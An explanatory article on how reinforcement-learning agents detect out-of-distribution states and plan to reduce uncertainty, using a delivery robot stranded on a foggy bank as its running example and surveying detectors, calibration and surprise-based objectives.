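# Uncertainty-reducing planning for agents in out-of-distribution states

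## What it means for an agent to be in an unfamiliar state

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses a series of actions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) state lies outside the range of situations covered by the agent's training, so its learned predictions and actions may be unreliable there. One response is uncertainty-reducing planning, in which the agent compares possible courses of action and prefers those that should leave it less uncertain. This tends to lead it back to familiar states. The methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, and from control engineering, where work on machines with uncertain models goes back to the early 1960s.

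Suppose a wheeled robot delivers parcels along a footpath. Its operator trained it on several months of runs, all on the path and in clear weather. One morning it slips on wet leaves and slides down a grass bank into fog. Its motors still work and the parcel is intact, but its cameras show almost uniform grey, the ground is softer than paving, and somewhere below is a canal that no training run came near.

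### State, observation and model

The state, s, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position, its speed and the ground's grip. An action, a, is a command to the wheels. The reward, r, is a number that scores each step, such as a point per metre of progress and a heavy penalty for a collision. States, actions and rewards, together with a rule for how the world responds, p(s′, r | s, a), where s′ is the next state, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of its return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

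In the fog the robot has no direct access to s. It has an observation, o, made up of camera images and sensor readings, which the state produces with probability p(o | s). That turns the problem into a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, describe the standard treatment. The agent keeps a belief b(s), a probability for every state it might be in, and updates it after each action by Bayes' rule:

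b′(s′) ∝ P(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum applies the action's effect to every possible state, and the factor in front weights each resulting state by how well it accounts for the new observation o′. If the robot rolls forward half a metre and its tilt sensor shows a steeper slope, the belief shifts toward the steeper parts of the bank.

Those probabilities often come from a learned world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) writes such a model as p_θ(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), which uses fitted parameters θ to predict the next state, the next observation and the reward from the current state and action. The state is often a compressed (latent) description that the model infers from past observations and actions. The delivery robot's world model learned from paving, so on grass the robot calculates its belief update correctly but uses probabilities that nobody has checked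 there.

### Outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the spread of states, observations and actions in the training data, and a state is familiar when that data covers it well. The field uses these terms more loosely. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) found no generally agreed definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and they distinguish a change in the source of the data from the limits of a particular model's competence. Competence is what matters for an agent that has to act, and a model can lack it even when the source hasn't changed. For example, a robot may fail at a leaf-covered bend that appeared only twice in its training data.

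The policy fails so badly on the bank because training only adjusts it until its actions score well on the training data. This doesn't constrain what it does on foggy grass, where it may output full throttle as readily as a stop. The policy's confidence is also a poor warning, because classification networks are often confidently wrong on OOD inputs, as Sinha and colleagues note.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *SeRO*, measured how much worse simulated robots perform in unfamiliar states. They trained each robot with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and then started it in states that training had never included. Average return over 100 episodes fell from 11,896 to −635 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, from 3,411 to 758 for a one-legged hopper, and from 5,555 to 0.86 for a four-legged walker. Some loss is inevitable, since an overturned robot makes little progress until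 it gets up, but a return of 0.86 suggests that the walker hardly ever started walking.

### How small errors compound

Small mistakes alone can put an agent in an unfamiliar state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard result for imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert's demonstrations. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visited, and a run lasts T steps. One error can take the agent to a state that the demonstrations never contained, and in the worst case it then errs on every remaining step. Since there are T chances to make a first error, and each can lead to up to T mistakes, the expected number of extra mistakes can reach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if errors did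 not compound. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow with the square of T.

Errors add less to the total cost if they are reversible. In a method called DAgger, Ross and colleagues let the learner drive, asked the expert for the right action in the states it reached, and retrained the learner on all the data. The relevant cost is about uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action adds to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the middle of the path, u is small because a good driver corrects a wobble in a few steps. At the top of the bank, u may be as large as the cost of the whole remaining run.

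Researchers have since disagreed about how widely the T² result applies. For deterministic experts, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a guarantee that does not depend on the length of the run, provided that training minimizes the log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action). Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such results require more precise imitation than is achievable when actions are continuous, as a steering angle is. In that setting, a smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the system damps out disturbances. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid this, and executing actions in short blocks also helped in their simulations.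 If the delivery robot learned by imitation, it is at risk of these exponentially growing errors, because it steers continuously and its demonstrations all stay close to the path.

Prediction errors in world models also compound over many steps, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Zidan and colleagues list this problem among the field's persistent challenges.

### A new place, new physics or a bad sensor

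*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) breaks one step of interaction into five factors, any of which can change: p(s) for the starting state, p(o | s) for the observation, p(a | s, o) for the action, p(s′ | s, a) for the dynamics and p(r | s, a, s′) for the reward. Three causes of novelty matter most for a robot in trouble.

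The robot can be in a new state while the world works as before, as when it slides onto the grass bank. Wibowo and colleagues reserve the term "distributional shift" for changes in the process that generates the data, so they would apply it here only if runs now began on the bank. A robot that slid there has reached a gap in its data, which is just as much of a problem as a shift.

The dynamics can change even when an agent follows its usual path, so that the same command in the same place has a different result. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a change in tyre friction. A stuck motor has much the same effect from the policy's perspective. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such faults leave no direct trace in a log that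 records only the commanded action.

A faulty sensor changes what the agent observes but not the environment itself. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, call this a sensory anomaly, in contrast to a semantic anomaly, which changes the environment's dynamics. They observe that a smudge on the lens produces a run of systematic errors, whereas most earlier tests used random noise. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for OOD detectors, simulates sensors that drop to zero and sensors whose signals cross, so that each reading looks plausible alone but no longer fits the others. Fog is also a sensory anomaly, even though no sensor is broken.

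Whether returning to a familiar place helps depends on why the agent's state is unfamiliar. A robot that has strayed from its path onto grass can solve the problem by driving back. Driving back won't clean a smudged lens, and worn tyres change how the robot moves even on the path. One cause can also lead to another, since a robot that steers by false readings soon reaches places it has never been.

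An agent may not be able to tell from observation alone what has changed. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts 70 percent of its runs on the left and the rest on the right, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later the proportions swap and the camera image is flipped. In both cases the agent sees "left" at the start of 70 percent of its runs. It can notice the difference only when it moves and its movements appear mirrored. The researchers write that working out an unknown cause from the data is still an open problem.

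### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Both may feel like even odds, but a dictionary settles only the second. For the robot, imagine four separately trained models (an ensemble) that each predict the chance of a wheel slip:

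- Wet cobbles, thousands of crossings in the data: 50, 50, 49 and 51 percent. Average 50.
- Grass bank, no crossings in the data: 5, 95, 10 and 90 percent. Average 50.

The models' average prediction is the same on the cobbles and the grass. On the cobbles, each model predicts even odds, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. The models' predictions differ from one another on the grass, which suggests that the uncertainty there comes from missing knowledge.

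The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra input feature can resolve uncertainty that had looked irreducible, as a moisture sensor might for the cobbles, and *Position* (2025) describes rival schools that classify the same error differently. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, finds a deeper fault in the textbook definition. In his construction, all the training data comes from one place, where outcomes are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the outcome at a second place. No amount of data from the first place reduces the uncertainty about the second, but one observation at the second removes it entirely. Similarly, another year of runs on the footpath would not establish whether the grass can bear the robot's weight.

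### Planning ahead

Before the robot acts, a planner uses the world model to predict the results of a candidate action sequence over a fixed number of steps, called the planning horizon H, and scores those results. At ten commands a second, H = 20 covers two seconds. The execution length is the number of planned actions the robot carries out before it observes and plans again. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans H steps, carries out the first action or first few, and then plans again. Chemical plants and refineries have used MPC since the 1980s.

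An open-loop plan fixes all its actions in advance, such as "reverse for two seconds". A closed-loop plan lets later actions depend on later observations, such as "reverse, but stop if the tilt grows". MPC can use open-loop plans and still respond to events because it replaces them so often, though how often varies a good deal. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, cite robot policies that run open-loop for half a second to a second at a time, which is a long time to act without using new observations on a slippery bank.

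### Going back or finding out

"Reduce uncertainty" is an ambiguous instruction because the robot can follow it by taking opposite actions. It can reverse up the bank toward paving that its models predict well, or creep forward to learn what is in the fog.

Trained agents show the same split. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) rewarded some agents for low surprise (the negative log-probability of what they observe) and others for high surprise. In a maze, the surprise-minimizer stood still and the maximizer found the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, only the minimizer learned to catch them. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) defines curiosity objectives as those that reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress, which puts them with the maximizer.

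Gathering information can be worthwhile even when it lowers immediate reward. In the Tiger problem, which Lauri and colleagues use as their running example, a treasure worth 10 lies behind one door and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. Opening a door has an expected value of −45 if the agent chooses at random and −6.5 after one listen. After two listens that agree, the belief reaches 97 percent and the value rises to about +6.7, well above what the agent loses by listening. Listening is harmless, however, unlike creeping toward a canal. Klenske and Hennig (2015) stress in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that nobody resets the system to a known state during a single ongoing run.

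Caution has a failure of its own. Let x be the robot's distance from the path and u its steering command, with xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + buₖ plus noise. The robot is unsure of b, the effect of steering, and has only an estimate with mean μ and variance σ². A controller that minimizes expected cost one step ahead chooses

u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²)

where U is the price of control effort. Set a, μ and U to 1 and x to 10. With no uncertainty the command is −5. With σ² near 10,000 it is −0.001, which is too weak to reveal much about b: if the noise has variance 1, σ² falls by about 1 percent. The next command is nearly as timid. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon, and the remedy starts with a longer horizon, because the benefit of probing shows up only in a plan of at least two steps.

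Kim and colleagues stress that prevention and recovery are different tasks. Prevention keeps the agent from leaving familiar states, usually by penalizing uncertain plans. Once the robot lies on the bank, every plan is uncertain, so a rule that forbids uncertainty excludes them all. Recovery means returning to familiar states and then doing the original job as well as before. Returning does not guarantee safety. If the footpath crosses a road, the crossing may be both the best-covered spot in the training data and the most dangerous place to be in fog.

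A designer first needs a test for whether the robot has left familiar states, since a false alarm would trigger a manoeuvre on a perfectly good path. The designer then chooses whether the robot should go back or gather information, because a planner can score action sequences only against a stated aim. Scoring also requires a horizon and an execution length, and the designer has to consider harm beyond that horizon, as in the canal example. Next, the designer can work out the way back, add a rule for stopping or calling a person when the robot knows of none, and test whether the whole system recovers. Sinha and colleagues add a further step after the robot returns, which is to retrain it on what it encountered so that the bank is less unfamiliar next time.

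## Detecting that the agent has left familiar states

A detector scores how familiar a state is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some scores need only the current state and a possible action, so a planner can use them to compare plans before the robot moves. Others also need an observation made after the action. A delivery robot can use these to confirm that it has slid off its path, but not to assess a manoeuvre before trying it.

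### Disagreement within an ensemble

The most common signal is the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Suppose K models each predict the next latent state from the current latent state z and an action a. If their predictions are μ₁ to μ_K, with average μ̄, the ensemble variance is

u(z, a) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖μₖ(z, a) − μ̄(z, a)‖²

The standard deviation of the four models' wheel-slip predictions is 0.7 percentage points on the cobbles and 43 on the grass. An ensemble's members make similar predictions on familiar data because the same training examples constrain them all. Elsewhere their predictions usually differ because they started training from different random weights. They can still share a mistake, as in a slippery-road test where an ensemble reported low uncertainty.

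Variance also picks up noise. When an action has very random results, models trained on a limited sample will estimate its average result differently even if the data covers it fairly well. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore have each member predict a full Gaussian distribution, whose width represents the noise. They measure disagreement between these distributions with the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

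u(z, a) = H(mixture of the K distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. Seo and colleagues use H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz because the divergence can then be computed exactly for Gaussians, without random sampling. The mixture's entropy includes both kinds of uncertainty, so subtracting the members' average entropy removes the noise they predict and leaves their disagreement.

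Suppose one of two members predicts that a wheel command will move the robot 0 cm and the other predicts 4 cm, so the variance of their mean predictions is 4 cm². If both give a standard deviation of 1 cm, their distributions barely overlap and the divergence is 0.67. If both give 10 cm, the gap is small compared with the noise and the divergence is only 0.02, although the variance is still 4 cm². The divergence can't exceed log K, which is 0.69 for two members, so it can't measure how much further apart the predictions are once they no longer overlap.

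Seo and colleagues keep one world model and train five to ten small networks to predict its latent states. Training an ensemble of K full world models would instead take K times as much compute. Calculating a prediction and its uncertainty takes under 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer, and the ensemble of small networks uses 2 to 4 GB of graphics memory. They concede that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's uncertainty faithfully.

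### Distance from the training data

A density estimate measures familiarity directly. The designer fits a probability density p to the latent states in the training data and scores a new state by u(z) = −log p(z), or a state and action together by −log p(z, a). One standard tool is a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into that of the data through reversible steps. This requires training one more network and evaluating it once per state. But densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions, and the latent states in Seo and colleagues' models contain 544 or 1,536 numbers.

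Nearest-neighbour distance measures how unfamiliar a latent state z is, without extra training. The score is u(z) = minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖, where the zᵢ are the latent states of the training examples, and many versions average over several neighbours. The agent has to store these latent states and search them at every step. The main weakness is that latent coordinates have no natural scale, so a change in the background may affect the distance more than an obstacle in a new position. Some methods also use this distance to steer an agent back toward states like those in its training data.

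The one-class support vector machine, an older method that needs less computation to train, draws a boundary around the training data and treats everything outside it as novel. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared it with two ensembles in video streaming, where a learned controller picks the video quality and a simple rule can take over. Training the boundary took less than eight seconds. Each policy in the first ensemble took about eight hours to train, and each value function (a network that predicts future reward) in the second took about four hours. All three detectors took 0.5 to 4 milliseconds per decision.

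To make the comparison fair, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three systems performed equally well on familiar network conditions. They then tested 30 mismatched pairs of training and test conditions. The policy ensemble did worst, scoring lower on average than choosing the video quality at random. The researchers suggest that separately trained policies can be equally good and still choose differently, so they disagree a lot even on familiar data and the threshold has to be high. For example, two good policies for the delivery robot might pass a puddle on opposite sides. Ensembles that predict what will happen next don't have this problem, because their members have a right answer to converge on.

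### Comparing the model with an observation

Many world models include an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent state, and a decoder, which turns the latent state back into an image. The reconstruction loss compares the original pixels xᵢ with the reconstructed pixels x̂ᵢ:

u = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

Computing reconstruction loss takes one pass through the encoder and decoder, but it detects unfamiliar states only if the encoder's training data is about as narrow as the agent's. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained an encoder and decoder on 200 simulated control tasks. Image quality was 38.3 dB on tasks from the training set and 17.3 dB on ten new ones, roughly a hundredfold increase in squared error. Wan 2.1, a general-purpose encoder trained on far more video, scored about 36.5 dB on both. Its reconstruction loss would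 not have shown that the tasks were new to the rest of the agent.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes the agent's estimate of the state. World models of the Dreamer family keep a memory h of what has happened so far. They first predict a distribution p(z | h) over the current latent state and then use the observation x to infer an updated distribution q(z | h, x). The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

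u = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

If the robot's model predicts a slope of 5° and the tilt sensor moves the estimate to 8°, with a standard deviation of 1° both times, the Bayesian surprise is 3²/2 = 4.5. A move to 6° gives only 0.5. This differs from ordinary surprise because a very improbable observation can leave the estimate unchanged. For instance, any exact pattern of static on a screen is improbable, but no pattern is more informative than another. Bayesian surprise takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes both distributions anyway. Its typical error is failing to distinguish a real but unexpected event from a broken sensor.

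The simplest signal of this kind is prediction error, u = ‖z_observed − z_predicted‖². *Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses it on a robot arm to detect when someone has moved an object or covered the camera. The error isn't scaled to each task's normal variation, so each task needed its own threshold: 0.0002 for stacking blocks, 0.0004 for pouring tea and 0.0012 for pressing a button.

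### A comparison in a simulated car

Seo and colleagues compared detectors on a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. Failure meant straying more than 0.6 metres from a centre line. None of the 1,000 training trajectories strayed that far, so the forbidden area was entirely unfamiliar and unfamiliarity could stand in for danger. For each detector, they built a safety filter and compared its judgments of which states were safe with the correct answers, calculated from the car's known dynamics. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states that the filter accepted and the share of unsafe states that it rejected.

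| Signal | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected | Balanced accuracy | Test runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Density of latent state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Density of latent state alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

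The density of the latent state alone is not enough to detect unfamiliar states, because a world model tends to map strange inputs onto familiar latent states. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a model with no data on a car entering a forbidden region predicts that a car driving in will jump to a safe spot elsewhere. That predicted state is common in the training data, so its density is high and the detector accepts it. The combination of the earlier state and the action is still rare, so a detector that also considers the action rejects a larger share of unsafe states, 0.87 instead of 0.56.

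The gap between variance and divergence is small here, perhaps because the car's motion contains little noise. It was wider when a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The arm failed in 18 percent of runs with variance and 20 percent with divergence, but it ran out of time in 28 percent of runs with variance and 8 percent with divergence, as one would expect if variance also flags ordinary noise.

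The threshold mattered more than the choice between those two signals. Raising the divergence threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states rejected from 0.95 to 0.43.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction sets a threshold using only familiar data. The operator of the delivery robot might hold back 19 ordinary runs from training, record the highest uncertainty score in each, and accept a false alarm on 10 percent of ordinary runs. With N scores and an accepted rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If the two highest scores are 0.42 and 0.61, the threshold is 0.42.

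If the next run is also ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the detector. A false-alarm rate of 10 percent requires at least nine runs, and a rate of 1 percent requires at least 99.

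The 10 percent false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, and the rate for a particular set may be higher. The share of ordinary runs below the threshold varies from set to set, and with 19 calibration runs it follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. There is therefore about an 8 percent chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 20 percent.

The operator ranks whole runs because consecutive moments in one run resemble each other and so aren't independent evidence. If each run is represented by its highest score, one noisy reading can raise the threshold and let unfamiliar states pass. Seo and colleagues therefore ignore the top 5 percent of scores within each run in the car task. This weakens the guarantee, which is now that in at least 95 percent of familiar runs, at least 95 percent of the steps stay below the threshold. A run of 1,000 steps could contain 50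 alarms and still count as normal. To avoid reacting to isolated alarms, Rotman and colleagues hand over control only after several in a row (three for the one-class boundary), which makes the reaction slower.

Conformal prediction limits false alarms on familiar data, but it does not guarantee that the detector catches OOD states, because the threshold is calculated only from familiar ones. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the 10 percent limit on ordinary runs but would also catch only 10 percent of unfamiliar ones. The guarantee also no longer holds if ordinary conditions change, for example when a detector calibrated on summer runs is used in winter. Seo and colleagues point out that a prediction below the threshold may still be wrong, since a model can be imprecise even in states that its data covers.

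### When to ignore a sensor

When an agent detects something unusual, it must still determine whether it is in an unfamiliar state or has a faulty sensor. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues assume a faulty sensor. Their agent looks for the subset of its sensor inputs that gives the lowest Bayesian surprise and ignores the rest. Six sensors have 63 non-empty subsets, so the researchers use a faster search that doesn't try them all. They also switch off random sensors during training, because a missing input would otherwise be surprising in itself. In the driving simulator CARLA, they corrupted up to five sensors with glare, blocked views and other faults, always leaving at least one sensor clean. The agent kept more of its reward than agents without the selection step.

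For an agent with a single camera and no other input, Zollicoffer and colleagues reject an image if its reconstruction loss is more than five standard deviations above normal and denoising doesn't help. The agent then acts on the state its world model predicts, and corrects that state when the next acceptable image arrives. On a four-lane driving task, this scored highest of the methods they compared under every type of corruption tested. The predictions gradually drift from the true state while the agent relies on them.

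Hu and colleagues go further and have a robot arm complete parts of a task using predicted states. Their controller is a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence. When the prediction error indicates that an object has moved, the arm waits for it to settle, and a separate tracking system measures how far it went. The arm shifts by the same distance, carries out the movement using predicted latent states in place of camera input, and then shifts back. Across ten simulated tasks with displaced objects, the method succeeded in 73.8 percent of trials, compared with 23.9 percent for a similar policy that had the tracker but no world model. On a real arm, the rates were 83.3 percent (25 of 30 trials) and 3.3 percent (1 of 30).

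These results depend on the tracker, because prediction can't determine where the object went. The task also has to begin in a familiar state, and the method performs poorly when several disturbances occur together or the gripper slips. On the simulated tasks without displaced objects, success fell from 93 percent with normal camera input to 61 percent when the arm used predictions alone after its first observations.

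Ignoring an observation is dangerous when the surprising thing is real. If a child steps onto the footpath, the robot's camera input becomes surprising while its wheel sensors still match the prediction, so a rule that minimizes surprise may discard the camera input. The same can happen on the grass bank, where the model predicted paving but the camera shows grass. An agent that rejects the image continues to act as if it were on the path. Zollicoffer and colleagues simulated sensor faults by adding noise, so the surprising input in their tests was usually wrong.

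The danger grows the longer an agent relies on predictions without new observations. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, tested whether a world model's latent states still contained information about an obstacle in CARLA. They trained a classifier to detect the obstacle from states that the model had updated with observations. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random obstacle case above a random clear one, was 0.85 on those states. On predicted states, the AUC fell steadily to 0.71 over 15 steps, where 0.5 is chance. This was a single training run, but the decline is worrying for an agent that drives with its camera switched off. The predictions would also miss any obstacle that appeared after the camera was switched off.

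An agent has better grounds for rejecting an input if another sensor that covers the same hazards contradicts it, and if the agent needs to rely on prediction only briefly. Without a second sensor, a surprising image is a reason to slow down or stop. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car relying on predictions could pull over.

### Predictions that drift back to the familiar

A planner has to estimate uncertainty along a whole sequence of predicted states, with no observations to correct them. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement remains informative there. They trained Dreamer-type world models on images from four simulated tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and controlling three types of running or hopping bodies), with five training runs per task and an ensemble of five predictors. They generated 50-step predictions from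 the states with the lowest and highest disagreement, then executed the same actions in the simulator to see what actually happened.

Prediction error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high and soon dropped to the level seen from familiar ones, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. When the model received observations along the way, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

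Berger and colleagues suggest that well-covered latent states act as attractors, pulling predictions toward them whether or not the real system would go there. Their plots of predicted paths fit this explanation, though they describe the plots as observations, not definitive findings. By contrast, when an ensemble predicted joint positions directly, without a latent image model, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high. The researchers used disagreement to choose the unfamiliar starts, which is a weakness of the design. Some of the later drop in disagreement could be regression to the mean, since extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones. That wouldn't explain why the error kept growing from familiar starts while disagreement stayed low.

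This is a serious problem for uncertainty-reducing planning. A robot on the grass bank could predict that almost any action sequence soon returns it to the path, because its model was trained on the path. A planner that searches for low uncertainty would then favour the sequences for which this false prediction is strongest. Keeping the highest disagreement seen so far in a sequence would preserve the early warning, though it wouldn't measure the later error. Observing more often addresses the cause more directly.

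Hansen and Wang are more optimistic about detecting such failures. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 427 hours of video from simulated tasks. They call predictions "hallucinations" when they look plausible but depart from reality, and they found three kinds. The encoder can misrepresent the scene, for example by redrawing an unseen maze with the walls of one from training. The model can predict much the same future whatever the agent does. A long prediction can also include an impossible event, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point is scored in Pong.

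All three of their warning signals come from the world model itself and need no extra training. One decodes a predicted latent state ẑ into an image and encodes it again:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

A state that changes a lot in the round trip may be unfamiliar. A second signal is the variance between predictions made from different random noise, and a third is how much a prediction changes during the steps that generate it. Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion. Across about 9,000 test sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with prediction quality.

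They also measured how well the signals identified tasks on which the model failed. For tasks where the model ignored actions, the signals had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.81 for nearest-neighbour distance. For tasks where its predictions were no better than repeating the last frame, the signals had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.73 for nearest-neighbour distance. But the amount of motion alone reached 0.93 on this second test, so the signals added little there beyond the fact that busy scenes are hard to predict.

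These findings are compatible with those of Berger and colleagues, because a signal can identify which scenes a model predicts badly without showing when a prediction starts to go wrong. Hansen and Wang compared whole sequences of 24 frames, whereas Berger and colleagues followed the error step by step over 50. The two studies also used different models and signals, and both were done entirely in simulation.

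Hansen and Wang then used the round-trip signal to make an agent seek out hallucinations by choosing actions that its model was likely to predict badly. The agent collected 50 trajectories in each of ten new tasks. After further training on data collected this way, the average score on the new tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Random actions scored 0.12, and training on an expert's data gave 0.36.

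## Deciding which uncertainty the agent should reduce

The delivery robot's designer must decide in advance which uncertainty the planner should reduce after an alarm. The robot could be uncertain about its next camera image, its position on the bank, or how grass affects its wheels, and an action that resolves one of these uncertainties may increase another. Researchers have expressed each as a formula.

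### Minimizing surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded simulated agents for reaching states like those they had already seen. The reward for a new state s is

r = log p_θ(s)

where p is a density with parameters θ, fitted to all the states since the episode (a single run) began. Each episode starts with an empty record. The policy chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives that state's log-probability. Only then does the algorithm add the state to the record and refit the density. After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy.

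Because the density keeps changing, the same state earns different rewards at different times. For example, a doorway that is surprising at first is ordinary a minute later. If the policy received only s, its reward would depend on history missing from its input, and the problem would no longer be a Markov decision process. Berseth and colleagues therefore add θ and the number of steps so far to the policy's input. For a Gaussian density, θ is a mean and a variance.

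With θ as an input, the policy can also accept surprise now to reduce it later. In a simulated haunted house, the agent learned to search for randomly placed doors to reach a room that its pursuers could not enter, even though the search itself was surprising. It learned this only with an added bonus for rarely visited states.

In Tetris, where blocks pile up whatever the player does, the surprise-minimizing agent stopped losing after 3,000 epochs of training and did as well as an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. A simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. When trained with either of two curiosity methods, the humanoid learned to jump off, because jumping led to a greater variety of falls.

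These environments are unstable, meaning that an agent that does nothing useful drifts into ever stranger states. To measure this, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states that different agents visited. In Tetris, the surprise-minimizer's entropy was 11.9 below a random player's, while a novelty-seeker's was only 1.5 above it. In the Atari game Berzerk, the surprise-minimizer's was 2.9 below the random player's and the novelty-seeker's was 17.2 above it. Berzerk had little disorder to remove, and the researchers expected their method to do badly on most Atari games for the same reason.

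A grass bank is fairly stable, so the least surprising option for a robot that has come to rest there is to stay. Restarting the record makes this worse. Suppose the record begins on the bank and the density is calculated from counts of each surface, with one imaginary observation of each so that no probability is zero. After 100 observations of grass, the next one has a surprise of 0.01 and a first glimpse of paving would have a surprise of 4.6, so the robot stays where it is in the fog.

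Berseth and colleagues also tried starting the record with earlier data. For a walking task, they loaded eight recorded walks of 256 steps each, and the humanoid learned faster and fell less. If the delivery robot's record started with its runs on the footpath, grass would be improbable from the first step, and the robot would have a reason to climb back.

### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, expresses an agent's goals as probabilities. The designer specifies a distribution p̃(o) over the observations that the agent should have, and the agent looks for the plan π with the lowest expected free energy, G. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it for a single future step as

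G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

where x is the hidden state, Q(x | π) is the agent's predicted belief before the observation and Q(x | o) is its belief afterwards. The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second is the expected information gain, which is Bayesian surprise averaged over everything the agent might observe. Its minus sign means that the agent looks for observations that will change its beliefs. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) adds a further term for information about the model's parameters, such as the grip of grass.

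The same quantity also splits into risk and ambiguity:

G(π) = KL(Q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)) + E[H(p(o | x))]

Risk is the gap between predicted and preferred observations. Ambiguity is the expected entropy of the observations given the state, so it measures how noisy the sensors are.

Suppose the robot has a sensor that reads "water" or "dry", and the robot assigns a 50 percent probability to the canal being just ahead. Its designer has set p̃ to 90 percent "dry". The robot can leave the sensor spattered with mud, which makes its readings random, wipe it, which makes them 90 percent accurate, or cover it, which makes them always "dry".

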